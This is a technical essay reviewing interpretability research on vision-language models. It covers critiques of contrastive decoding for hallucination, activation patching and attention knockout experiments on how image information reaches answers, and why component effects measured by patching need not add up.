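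The improvements are large for one model. POPE is a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, and half of the correct answers are "yes". The absent objects in the questions are either chosen at random, common in the dataset ("popular"), or likely to appear with what is in the picture ("adversarial").

| LLaVA-1.5, accuracy | Original | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.49% | 89.10% |
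| Popular | 79.98% | 87.53% |
| Adversarial | 76.03% | 81.70% |

In the introduction to the EMNLP version, Li and colleagues report an improvement of "over 10%" in F1. This is true only of the relative improvement on the popular set, where F1 rose by 8 points, from 79.48 to 87.50.

Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model that appears only in the EMNLP version. On the random set, the model found more of the objects that were present (71.60%, up from 69.07%), but a smaller share of its "yes" answers was correct (98.17%, down from 99.71%). Both changes are typical of a model that has become more likely to answer "yes".

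Another reason for doubt is how the score changes with the number of examples used to compute the directions. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions whose answers are graded by a language model, the average score was 2.45 with 25 examples, 2.82 with 50, 2.62 with 75 and 2.58 with 100. An estimate of a stable effect should become more precise with more data, but the score peaked at 50, the researchers' default. This could be noise in a small benchmark, or it could mean that the most accurate estimate does not give the best correction.

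### Visual contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Sicong Leng and others introduced in 2023, needs neither extra branches nor training. It runs the model on the original image v and on a copy v′ with added noise, then combines the logits for each possible next word:

contrastive logit = logit(v) + α × [logit(v) − logit(v′)]

The reasoning resembles that of CF-VQA. With a noisy image the model has to rely more on its language prior, so subtracting that run's logits should weaken the prior's influence. Suppose the logits for "yellow" and "green" are 3 and 2.5 with the photograph, and 3 and 1 with the noisy copy. If α is 1, the contrastive logits are 3 and 4, and the answer changes from "yellow" to "green".

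The expression in brackets is the total effect of the image, with the noisy copy as the reference and the question held fixed. VCD enlarges this effect but doesn't separate the part that passes through fusion from the part that bypasses it. The noisy run also isn't a text-only run, since the model still receives something that looks like an image.

VCD also applies a plausibility constraint, which excludes every word whose original probability is below a fraction β (usually 0.1) of the most probable word's. The constraint is meant to stop the subtraction from promoting absurd words, but it can improve accuracy by itself. In an example from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), a model asked about a mobile phone assigns 91.2% to the correct answer, "no", and 8.8% to "yes". If it samples its answer, it is wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the threshold is 9.12%, so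 the constraint excludes "yes" and the model is always right. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable word, would have had the same effect.

### Gains without a causal estimate

Yin and colleagues found that VCD mostly changes answers from "no" to "yes". Given a noisy image, LLaVA-1.5-7B tends to say that objects are absent, so subtracting the noisy run favours "yes". Whether this helps depends on how often the model already says "yes". On POPE's random COCO questions, the model said "yes" only 39.2% of the time, although half the correct answers were "yes". VCD raised this share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about images from another dataset, GQA, the model already said "yes" too often, at 54.0%. VCD raised the share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

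They then improved the score with two changes that don't reduce hallucination. Asking the model to answer "yes" if possible gave 87.6% on the random COCO questions. Changing every near-tie to "yes" gave 89.6%, more than VCD. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, both changes scored higher than VCD on these questions (90.2% and 90.0% against 89.2%).

The plausibility constraint explains most of the remaining gains reported when the model samples its answers. The constraint alone brought LLaVA-1.5-7B to within 0.1 points of VCD on the popular and adversarial GQA questions, but VCD kept a 1.2-point advantage on the random questions.

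Given these results, the gains of Li and colleagues also need to be compared with greedy decoding before anyone credits them to a causal correction. Their uncorrected LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.49%, 79.98% and 76.03% on the three sets. With greedy decoding alone, Yin and colleagues measured 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on COCO questions, though the selection of questions may differ.

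Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested how much VCD's correction depends on the image. They replaced the correction with a constant, which they added to the log-odds of "yes" for all 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. The best constant, 0.84, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% for VCD. They chose this constant using the same questions, which gives it a slight advantage, but using VCD's average correction as the constant still gave 86.48%. Varying the correction from question to question therefore made VCD less accurate.

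The researchers also examined the model's "yes" answers, of which 257 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. A useful correction would make "yes" less likely for the hallucinations. VCD instead raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.32 for the hallucinations and 3.60 for the correct answers. It raised them for 96.5% of the hallucinations. Ranking the answers by how strongly VCD opposed them distinguished hallucinations from correct answers with a probability of 0.523, where chance is 0.5. When the researchers deliberately added a much smaller selective correction, the test detected it.

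Two related methods did better than chance in this ranking, so their corrections contain some information about hallucination. Instruction contrastive decoding, which subtracts a run with a misleading instruction, reached 0.639. Self-introspective decoding, which subtracts a run with only the least informative image tokens, reached 0.691. However, self-introspective decoding still raised "yes" for both groups, by 1.61 for hallucinations and 3.11 for correct answers. Its accuracy of 85.89% was below that of the best constant.

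For image descriptions, Bendre and colleagues replaced the correction at every word with random noise of similar size, keeping the plausibility constraint. An absent object appeared in 57.2% of captions with VCD, 51.4% with the noise and 50.0% with greedy decoding. The noise was small, so that run was probably close to ordinary sampling with the constraint, which gave 53.4%. The test shows that VCD's correction was unnecessary for the improvement, but not that noise helps. They tested the constant and the noise only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, though greedy decoding also beat VCD on captions from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

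### Accuracy as evidence for an estimate

Accuracy is a weak check on an estimated direct effect because very different estimates can lead to the same answer. In the banana example, the sums are 3 for "yellow" and 2.5 for "green", and the question favours "yellow" by 2. Subtracting any estimate above 0.5 from the score of "yellow" changes the answer to "green". Estimates of 0.6 and 20 are both far from 2, but either one produces the correct answer.

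Subtracting a perfect estimate can also lower accuracy. If a photograph of ripe bananas is so blurred that the joint branch slightly favours "green", removing the question's direct effect replaces a correct "yellow" with a wrong "green". The prior helps in that case, as it often does when the test data resemble the training data. Therefore, neither CF-VQA's lower accuracy on VQA v2 nor its higher accuracy on VQA-CP is evidence of whether its causal estimate is correct.

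Checking the estimate requires measuring the same effect again. In an existing model, this means changing the input while holding a specified internal state fixed, then comparing the resulting change in score with the estimate.

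## Tracing the image's effect through the model's layers

When a photograph of ripe bananas replaces one of green bananas, the change must reach the final position from the image positions to affect the model's answer. Activation patching between the runs on the two photographs shows which positions carry the change at each layer.

### Patching step by step

1. Choose two images that call for different answers to the same question, such as green and ripe bananas with "What colour are the bananas?" Keep the pair only if the model answers correctly for both.
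2. Run the model on the ripe bananas and store the vector at every position in every layer.
3. Run the model on the green bananas. At one layer, overwrite the vectors at the image positions with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record the probability of "yellow". Then repeat with the question's positions and with the final position, at each layer of interest.

Salazar and colleagues turn the result into a restoration score:

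restoration score = (P_patched − P_green) / (P_ripe − P_green)

Each P is the probability of "yellow". If it is 0.05 with the green bananas, 0.85 with the ripe ones and 0.65 after patching, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. With the green bananas as the reference, the numerator is the image's pure indirect effect through the copied vectors and the denominator is its total effect, so the copied vectors carry three quarters of the total effect.

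A patch can also push the answer in the wrong direction, which makes the score negative. Salazar and colleagues set negative scores to zero. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, kept them in a similar measure, the mediation fraction. They erased an object from each photograph with inpainting software, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run on the original into the run on the erased version. They measured the outcome by perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the correct answer more probable. If perplexity is 5 for the erased version and 2 for the original, a head that lowers it to 4.4 has a fraction of 0.2, and a head that raises it to 5.6 has a fraction of −0.2. Many heads had negative fractions, especially in InternVL-3.5, and setting those fractions to zero would have hidden these heads'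 effects.

At the input to the first layer, the image positions must carry the whole effect, because the words are the same in both runs. After the last layer, the final position must carry it, because the model produces its answer from that position. The route between these two points varies by model and task.

### Blocking a route instead of replacing its content

Attention knockout blocks attention between two groups of positions. It adds minus infinity to the relevant attention scores before the model converts them to weights, which sets those weights to zero. If accuracy falls, the model needed the blocked route under the conditions of the test.

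The block also increases the attention weights on the routes that stay open, because the weights must add up to 1. If the final position gave 20% of its attention to the image and 50% to the question, blocking the image raises the question's share to 62.5%. Patching doesn't close any route, but it can create the unnatural internal states described earlier.

### Two routes in one model

Salazar and colleagues used both methods to find out when a model uses the direct pathway, from the image positions to the final position, and when it uses the text-mediated pathway, through the question positions. They report most of their results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The three tasks were naming an object (recognition), locating one object relative to another (spatial relations), and locating an object in the picture (localisation). Each task had 400 synthetic images of coloured shapes and a set of more natural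 images. For the natural spatial tasks, the second image was a mirror image of the first, with left and right swapped.

They first patched the question positions in all layers at once. The image positions then contain information from one image and the question positions contain information from the other, so the answer shows which source the final position uses. The table gives the share of answers that matched the information at the question positions.

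| Task | Synthetic images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | 0% | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time showed at which layers the information moves between positions. For spatial relations, the effect came from patching the image positions in early layers, the question positions in middle layers and the final position in the last layers. For recognition, patching the image positions still had an effect deep into the network, and patching the question positions had no visible effect at any layer.

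In the localisation task, the image's effect took different routes through the model for photographs and synthetic images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model has to find the named object among others in a photograph before it can locate it, whereas a synthetic image contains a single shape on a white background. The model's 100% accuracy on the synthetic task comes from comparing only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right". For 184 of the 400 unmodified synthetic images, its most probable word was "center", which was not a valid answer.

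The prompt can also change the route. With the instruction "Answer with a single word", recognition used the direct pathway. When the prompt listed the possible answers, patching the question positions had a substantial effect in several layers, although accuracy hardly changed. This is plausibly because the model can compare the image with each listed answer at that answer's position. Neither listing the answers nor rewording the question changed the main route for the other two tasks. Across four wordings of the synthetic spatial question, 86.5% to 98% of answers followed the question positions.

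The pattern held in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and, with somewhat lower scores, in InternVL3.5-4B. LLaVA-1.5, however, used the text-mediated pathway for synthetic localisation as well.

### Text positions and text input

The synthetic spatial task depends entirely on the image, even though the image's information reaches the answer through the text positions. When a black image replaced the picture, accuracy fell from 100% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four answers. The 98.0% for spatial relations is not evidence that the model relies on language, because the two runs differed only in the image. An answer that followed the question positions was following information from the other image that had already reached those positions.

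One vector can hold information from both the image and the text. At the word "bananas", it may contain both the yellow expected from the word and the green of the photograph. Patching from a run with a different photograph and the same question tests the image's contribution. Testing the text's contribution requires changing the words, for example by replacing a caption that says "yellow bananas" with a neutral one.

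The text-mediated pathway doesn't prove that the model fuses the image with the question, because the question positions could hold a copy of the visual information that would be the same under any question of that length. Testing for fusion requires changing the question as well as the image.

### Why questions about colour point to the image positions

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, seem at first to contradict the results for spatial relations. They gave nine models images of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and copied in vectors from a run on the ordinary yellow one at a single layer, usually around the middle of the network. Copying the vectors at all positions changed the answer from the altered colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of 100 cases per model. Copying only those at the image positions did so in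 51% to 84% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% for the text positions and 0% to 1% for the final position.

The task accounts for much of the difference. Naming a colour is similar to recognition, and Salazar and colleagues also found that the text positions had almost no effect on recognition. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did not run the patching test on spatial relations, so their result doesn't show that text positions are unimportant in general.

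Even for colour, the claim that text positions provide no causal information is too strong for one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Copying the image positions changed 57 answers, and copying all positions changed 82. The other positions therefore affected the answer in about 25 cases, but only when the image positions changed too.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the changes from "blue" to "yellow" as switches from the image to the language prior. However, the copied vectors came from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" was also the correct answer for that picture. The experiment shows that the image positions carry the colour, but it can't show that a prior took over. None of the 900 patched runs switched from "yellow" to "blue", which is unsurprising because nothing in the copied vectors favoured blue.

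The format of the prompt may matter as well. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions about photographs that they had blurred, darkened or covered in noise. They then restored the vectors from the clean photograph. At the first layer they tested, restoring the image positions recovered 92% to 100% of the answers that the damage had made wrong, but at the last layer it recovered at most 2%. Restoring all the positions after the image recovered 1–3% at the first layer and 99–100% at the last. These positions include the final one, which Salazar and colleagues tested separately, so the rise doesn't show that the question's own positions still mattered in the late layers.

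Bhutani and colleagues found that the image positions had lost half their effect by about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and about layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched the image positions in the same models at deeper layers, 12 and 18 respectively, and still changed 77 and 57 answers out of 100. Depth therefore can't explain the difference between the two studies' results. Bhutani and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did not, which fits the finding that listing answers moves information to the question positions. The tasks also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of listing the answers.

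### How many positions, and how late

A patch can fail because it replaces too little. In runs where the model had wrongly said whether an object was present, Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, replaced the vector at a single position with one from a case with the opposite answer. The position was the first in the prompt, the last image position or the last text position. Patching any one layer and position corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most one of 50 in InternVL3.

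In 68% to 91% of the errors, the correct answer was readable at the last text position in the middle layers. Zhang concludes that this readable signal does not cause the final answer, which may be right, but the failed patches are weak evidence for it. A picture occupies many positions, so replacing one leaves the rest of the original picture in place. When the final position is replaced halfway through the network, the later layers can still read the original picture again. This would also explain the 0% to 1% that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured at the final position.

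Patching the final position works well later in the network. Lietzow and colleagues patched only that position and found that most of the effect built up in a range of layers that began between 52% and 76% of the way through the model. They varied the question instead of the picture, asking for the colour shown in one run and the usual colour in the other. The patch therefore traced the question's effect, and a high restoration score meant that the copied vector carried what the question had asked for. They calculated the score from the difference between the two colours' logits rather than from a probability.

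At most 4.8% of the attention heads stood out for their effect on the answer when patched. Lietzow and colleagues took the heads that moved the answer towards that of the copied run and set their output at the final position to zero. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the colour in the picture. They conclude that the models answer from the image by default and need these heads to answer from memory.

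The size of that contrast depends partly on how they chose the heads. Comparing two differently worded questions selects heads that respond to the wording. When they instead chose heads by changing the picture and keeping the question, zeroing those heads altered 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. This is still below 68%, but it means that zeroing the heads considerably disrupts vision in some models. Lietzow and colleagues propose testing each question with each picture, which would show whether the heads respond to the conflict or just to one of the inputs.

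### Where the model chooses between sources

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchors*, looked for the positions at which a model selects one of two conflicting sources. In one example, the picture shows two people, the passage implies three, and the instruction is to answer from the picture. The researchers kept the cases where the model followed the instruction, then blocked attention between groups of positions in several neighbouring layers at a time.

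In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, blocking the instruction's access to the picture or the passage disrupted the choice far more than blocking the answer's direct access to either. Blocking the answer's access to the instruction in layers 20 to 25 largely stopped the model from following it. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate vectors, to see which answer scored higher at the instruction positions. The requested source's answer scored higher about half the time in early layers, which is chance level, and over 95% of the time in deep layers.

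To test whether the instruction positions cause the final answer or only agree with it, Zhang and colleagues also intervened on attention heads at those positions. Setting the output of 40 selected heads (about 5% of the total) to zero reduced obedience by almost 60 percentage points when the instruction was to use the text, while zeroing 40 random heads had little effect. Strengthening the selected heads made the model follow the instruction in nearly 60% of the cases where it had originally disobeyed.

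The prompt's layout helps explain this result. The instruction came after both the picture and the passage, so its positions could draw on both. In a model where each position uses only earlier ones, an instruction placed first could not be used to compare the two sources at its own positions, and the comparison would have to happen elsewhere. The result is also compatible with the heads that Lietzow and colleagues found at the final position. The instruction positions could select the source, and the final position could then retrieve the answer. Lietzow and colleagues did not intervene at earlier positions, so they could not have detected the selection there.

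### Fallback routes

Salazar and colleagues' warning that a model may switch pathways when one is blocked rests on results such as these, for recognition on natural images:

| Intervention in Qwen3-VL-4B | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the question positions from a run on another image | 3.3% of answers follow them |
| Block the final position's attention to the image | Accuracy rises by 1.4 points |
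| Block the question positions' attention to the image | Accuracy falls by 2.7 points |
| Show random noise, with the question positions copied from a run on the real image | 81.9% of answers are correct |

The first result suggests that recognition uses the direct pathway, yet blocking that pathway does not impair recognition. The last result shows that this is because the question positions also hold enough information to identify the object, and the model can use it when the image positions offer nothing useful. A researcher with only the knockout result would conclude that the direct pathway plays no part in recognition. Salazar and colleagues argue that such differences between methods explain several disagreements in earlier work.

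The same results could occur without the rerouting they describe. Suppose the image positions always add 6 to the log-odds of the correct object over the other one, and the question positions always add 2. Copying the question positions from the other image lowers the total from 8 to 4, so every answer still follows the image positions. The restoration score is 0.02 when calculated from probabilities, which would look like no effect on a graph. Calculated from log-odds, it is 0.25, because the patch covers 4 of the 16 points between the two ordinary runs. If noise instead removes the contribution of the image positions, the remaining 2 still gives the correct object a probability of 0.88. In this example, the text-mediated pathway was always in use but was too weak to change the answer when it disagreed with the image positions. Repeating the patching with log-odds would help distinguish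 this from a true fallback.

Bhutani and colleagues found layers in which either the image positions or the positions after them were enough to recover at least half of the answers. This range was 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA-1.5 and 4.4 in Gemma 4. They also point out that a test of necessity and a test of sufficiency can be the same run. Copying damaged image vectors into the clean run tests whether the image positions are necessary. Copying clean vectors from the positions after the image into the damaged run tests whether those later positions are sufficient. In both cases, the layer ends up with damaged image vectors followed by clean ones, so the answers must be identical.

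Knockout and patching results do not always agree. In LLaVA-1.5, patching suggested that the model recognises shapes through the direct pathway. But when Salazar and colleagues blocked the question positions' attention to the image, accuracy fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image. The direct pathway was still open and should have been enough. Perhaps the block disrupted the question positions so badly that the final position could no longer use the image, or perhaps patching missed a contribution from the text positions. A large fall in accuracy after a knockout therefore does not prove that the blocked route normally carries the answer.

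Sound and video can substitute for each other in the same way. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to describe the sounds in video clips. Half the clips had their own soundtrack and half had one from elsewhere. While the model wrote its description, the researchers blocked its attention to the audio or the video positions in nine neighbouring layers at a time. A language model then graded the descriptions.

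With the original soundtrack, blocking the audio lowered the score for describing sounds by only about 10%. Selvakumar and colleagues infer that the model was using the picture to work out the sounds. It could equally have used the audio when it was available and relied on the picture only when the audio was blocked, since sounds such as a dog's barking are easy to guess from video.

When the soundtrack comes from another source, the picture no longer helps the model describe the sound. In this setting, blocking the audio in the deepest layers lowered the score by up to half, so the model uses the sound to some extent. Blocking the video improved the descriptions of the sound by about 50% in relative terms, which suggests that the picture had been interfering. Some of that improvement may come from the block itself, because it shifts attention from the video to the remaining positions, including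 the audio. Replacing the video's vectors with those from another silent scene, and letting the model recompute attention, would test for interference without forcing that shift.

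## Checking whether component effects add up

Patching measures the effect of one part of a model at a time, and researchers often report these effects as shares of the total, as in "the image encoder accounts for a third of the effect". The other parts account for the remaining two thirds only if the effects of all the parts add up to the total, and in a neural network they often don't.

### A third of the bias in GLIP

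Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported an early figure of this kind in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, a study of gender bias in GLIP. GLIP is a detector that takes a picture and a list of object names and marks the objects it finds. It encodes the image and the text separately, then combines them in a fusion module.

Their bias score counts false positives, where the model reports an object that isn't in the picture. For each kind of object, they compare the false positive rate (FPR) on pictures of men with the rate on pictures of women, then add up the absolute differences:

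bias = Σ |FPR(object, men) − FPR(object, women)|

The score across 66 kinds of object in the MSCOCO dataset is 1.434, or about 2 percentage points per object. False positives for pets and furniture tend to be more common in pictures of women, and false positives for vehicles in pictures of men.

The researchers altered the input by either masking the person's pixels or replacing "man" or "woman" in the text with "person". To measure the direct effect, they altered the input but kept a set of attention heads in their original state. To measure the indirect effect, they left the input unchanged but put those heads in the state they have under the altered input.

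| | MSCOCO | PASCAL-SENTENCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original bias score | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Person masked in the input | 0.967 (−32.57%) | 0.664 (−12.98%) |
| Gender word replaced in the input | 1.212 (−15.48%) | 0.720 (−5.64%) |
| Only the fusion heads altered, as if the person were masked | −18.13% | −10.80% |
| Only the fusion heads altered, as if the word were replaced | −13.18% | −0.53% |

In the abstract of the published version, Weng and colleagues give 12.63% instead of 12.98% for the image on PASCAL-SENTENCE. The scores in the table support 12.98%.

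The 32.57% is the total effect of masking the person in the input divided by the whole bias score, or (1.434 − 0.967) / 1.434. It therefore measures the effect of the picture rather than that of the image encoder. When the researchers altered only the attention heads in the image encoder, they got about 53% of the masking effect, or roughly 17% of the bias score.

This difference affects the paper's conclusion that the image encoder contributes more to the bias than the fusion module does. The effect through the fusion heads was 0.260, or 55.7% of the masking effect, slightly more than the encoder's 53%. To rank the two, Weng and colleagues seem to have compared the effect of masking the input (32.57%) with the effect through the fusion heads (18.13%).

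### Why these shares don't have to sum to 100%

The encoder's 53% and the fusion module's 55.7% add up to 109% because the encoder's output feeds the fusion module. Altering the encoder also alters the fusion heads, so both figures include some of the same effect. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* reports even larger overlaps. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, one language layer contributes 111% and one vision layer 78%. A single share can exceed 100% when the rest of the model has an effect in the opposite direction.

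There is no single correct way to divide up such an overlap. If one mediator affects another, the cause can affect the outcome through the first mediator only, the second only, both, or neither. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) shows 24 valid ways to split the total effect among these four paths, compared with two for a single mediator.

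The image and text figures don't have to sum to 100% either, since they measure two different changes to the input. Weng and colleagues found that intervening on both modalities reduced the bias more than intervening on either one, but by less than the sum of the separate reductions. This could be because the image and text carry some of the same gender information, or because the score uses absolute values. Suppose the false positive rate for handbags is 5 points higher for women, and each change lowers the gap by 3 points. If the effects add, making both changes brings the gap to −1, whose absolute value is 1, so the measured reduction is 4 points rather than 6.

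Part of the bias score is noise rather than gender bias. When the researchers randomly split the MSCOCO pictures of men into two halves and compared the halves, the score was still 0.278, and for women it was 0.359. If about 0.32 of the 1.434 score is noise, masking the person removes 42% of the rest. The same correction on PASCAL-SENTENCE raises the image's figure from 13% to 25%. These corrections are probably too large, because the halves contain fewer pictures than the full groups and so produce more noise.

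Even the direct and indirect effects of one change may not add up to its total effect. Weng and colleagues take their definitions from Vig and colleagues, who pair the natural direct effect with the pure indirect effect. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* that this pair is guaranteed to sum to the total effect only in linear models. They instead use the total indirect effect, measured in log-odds. This effect includes the interaction, so it and the natural direct effect always sum to the total effect.

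### Restoring an activation and removing it

Patching can go in either direction. With x as the normal input and x₀ as the altered one, a researcher can restore an activation by copying its normal value into the altered run, or remove it by copying its altered value into the normal run. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that these two procedures measure different effects:

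- restoring: Y(x₀, M(x)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)), the pure indirect effect
- removing: Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x₀)), the total indirect effect

The difference between them is the interaction:

interaction = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x₀, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x₀)) + Y(x₀, M(x₀))

This is the mediated interaction from the first section, which here measures how much the activation's effect depends on everything that bypasses the activation. Weng and colleagues copied states from the masked picture into the run on the intact picture, so their indirect effect measures the effect of removing the intact picture's states and includes this interaction.

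Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a text-only model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The altered sentence used other names and repeated none of them. The table gives effects on the right name's logit minus the wrong name's logit, with each head's rank in brackets.

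| Head | Restoring | Removing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, which copies the right name | +2.575 (1st) | +0.294 (12th) | −2.281 |
| L9H6, which also copies it | +1.085 (2nd) | −0.473 (142nd) | −1.558 |
| L5H5, which helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 (19th) | +1.082 (2nd) | +1.062 |

L9H6 ranks among the three most harmful heads when judged only by removing activations, but second best when judged only by restoring them. Restoring L5H5 by itself has almost no effect because it works only together with other heads that are active in the normal run.

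Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give a similar example from medicine. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and in their simplified account the inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues, because otherwise it heals. They argue that such an interaction is useful information about the disease rather than a statistical nuisance.

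The sign of the interaction alone does not identify its cause. The large negative value for L9H9 suggests that other heads can do the same job, and GPT-2 does have backup heads for copying names. Four of these behave like the main name-copying heads and also have negative interactions. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the main heads, the effect of three of the four barely changed.

### Why there is always a bypass, and how much it can matter

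Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the existing vector, so the earlier vector also passes the layer unchanged, by a route called a skip connection. When a researcher patches one head, later layers still receive that vector and the output of the other heads, all computed from the run's own input. Every head and feed-forward network therefore has a bypass. Only a patch of a complete layer leaves no bypass, so it always carries 100% of the total effect.

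Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ d_M × d_B × c

Here d_M is how far changing the input moves the activation, d_B is how far it moves the bypass, and c is the largest second derivative of the output in the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either distance is zero, or if the later layers simply add the two contributions.

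For example, suppose the output is the product of the activation and the bypass, and both start at 2. If the input change raises each to 3, the output rises by 5, from 4 to 9. Raising only one of them adds 2, so the two separate effects total 4 and the interaction is the remaining 1, or 20% of the total. If the input change instead raises each to 5, the output rises by 21. Each separate effect is now 6 and the interaction is 9, or 43% of the total. Tripling both increases triples the separate effects but multiplies the interaction by nine.

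The experiments fit this pattern. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by each procedure and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical. On subject-verb agreement, where the altered sentence changes one word between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.996. On the task with names, it was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. These results come from different tasks and models, so a better comparison is within the names task in GPT-2 small, where the correlation was 0.919 when the altered sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used entirely new ones.

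This also explains why Vig and colleagues found little difference between the two effects in one of their experiments. They changed only one pronoun in each sentence, which moves the activations very little.

### What this suggests for images

All these correlations come from text-only models, so what follows is an inference. Replacing a whole photograph changes the objects, background and lighting, which moves activations at nearly every image position. This makes both distances in the bound large, which allows a large interaction. Changing only the colour of the bananas should move fewer activations, so restoring and removing should give more similar results. However, the bound is only an upper limit, and a small edit can still produce an interaction if the output is strongly curved.

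The choice of alteration affects results from image models. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) tested both pairs of images that differ in meaning and images altered by random noise. Feed-forward networks in the middle layers appeared most important with the image pairs, while those in later layers appeared most important with noise. The comparison didn't measure interactions between components, so interactions may not explain the difference.

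A small edit that changes a single attribute is good for finding the parts that process that attribute, but not the parts needed for the task in every case. If both photographs show bananas in the same place, the heads that locate the bananas do the same thing in both runs, so patching them has no effect. The same happened in GPT-2. Swapping the two names left a repeated name in both sentences, and L5H5 dropped out of the top 26 heads.

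The choice between restoring and removing a component also matters when researchers compare a vision-language model before and after fine-tuning instead of comparing two images. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) studied the heads that match a point in one picture with the corresponding point in another. Inserting only these heads' fine-tuned attention into the original model recovered 21% to 51% of the gain from fine-tuning. This test measures restoration. Putting the original attention back into the fine-tuned model would measure removal, and the result could be quite different if the heads interact with the other parts that fine-tuning changed.

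### Heads that drive and resist a false premise

Even when researchers measure every head, the scores can be misleading if the effects are spread unevenly. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models questions with a false premise, such as the presence of an object that isn't in the picture. They also asked a neutral question about the same picture, copied one head's activation from the neutral run into the misleading one, and measured the change in the log-probability of the false answer relative to the correct one. A drop meant that the head's original activation had been promoting the false answer, and a rise meant that it had been suppressing it.

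The driving scores added up to 1.51 times the resisting scores on average, but they were spread over more heads. The five strongest heads accounted for 14.0% of the driving total and 27.2% of the resisting total.

Jiang and colleagues tested the heads together by setting the heads' outputs to zero while the models wrote answers. Disabling the driving heads lowered the rate of false answers about objects from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3-8B and from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Disabling the resisting heads raised the rate. Disabling 30 of each often brought it back to its original level or higher, even though the driving heads' scores had the larger total.

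The uneven spread could explain this without any interaction. If the resisting heads' scores total 1, the five strongest account for 0.27, while the five strongest driving heads account for about 0.21 (14.0% of the driving total of 1.51). Selecting equal numbers of the strongest heads from each group can therefore remove more resistance than drive.

The scores may still contain interactions, because Jiang and colleagues patched in only one direction. They measured the effect of replacing a head's activations in the misleading run with those from the neutral run, so each score includes any interaction between the head and the paths that bypass it. A head might resist strongly only because the driving heads are active. Copying activations from the misleading run into the neutral one would test this. In either direction, the scores measure the effect of the question's wording, since the picture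 was the same in both runs.

### Before reporting a share

The basic check needs only one more run per component than ordinary patching. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much of the difference in a model's output between green and ripe bananas passes through a group of heads. The log-odds of "green" below are invented.

| | Heads as with ripe bananas | Heads as with green bananas |
|---|---|---|
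| Picture of ripe bananas | −3 | −1 |
| Picture of green bananas | 2.4 | 3 |

The total effect is 6. Restoring the heads adds 2, or 33% of the total, while removing them subtracts only 0.6, or 10%. The interaction is −1.4. The researcher should report both effects and the interaction, since neither percentage alone describes the heads' contribution. If both effects had been about 2, the researcher could have fairly said that a third of the total effect passes through these heads.

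Averaging the restoring and removing scores hides the interaction, as Shapley values do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) ranks components by this average, which amounts to the pure indirect effect plus half the interaction. In that study, removing the strongest attention layers had a much larger effect than restoring them, which readers can see only because the paper also reports the two scores separately.

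The researcher should also patch groups of components, because components can interact. In another GPT-2 task, disabling one feed-forward network lowered the score by 0.374 and disabling another lowered it by 0.517, but disabling both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Each partly made up for the loss of the other. A backup head can likewise look unimportant until the heads it backs up are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports one whose direct contribution then rose from 0.07 to 0.21.

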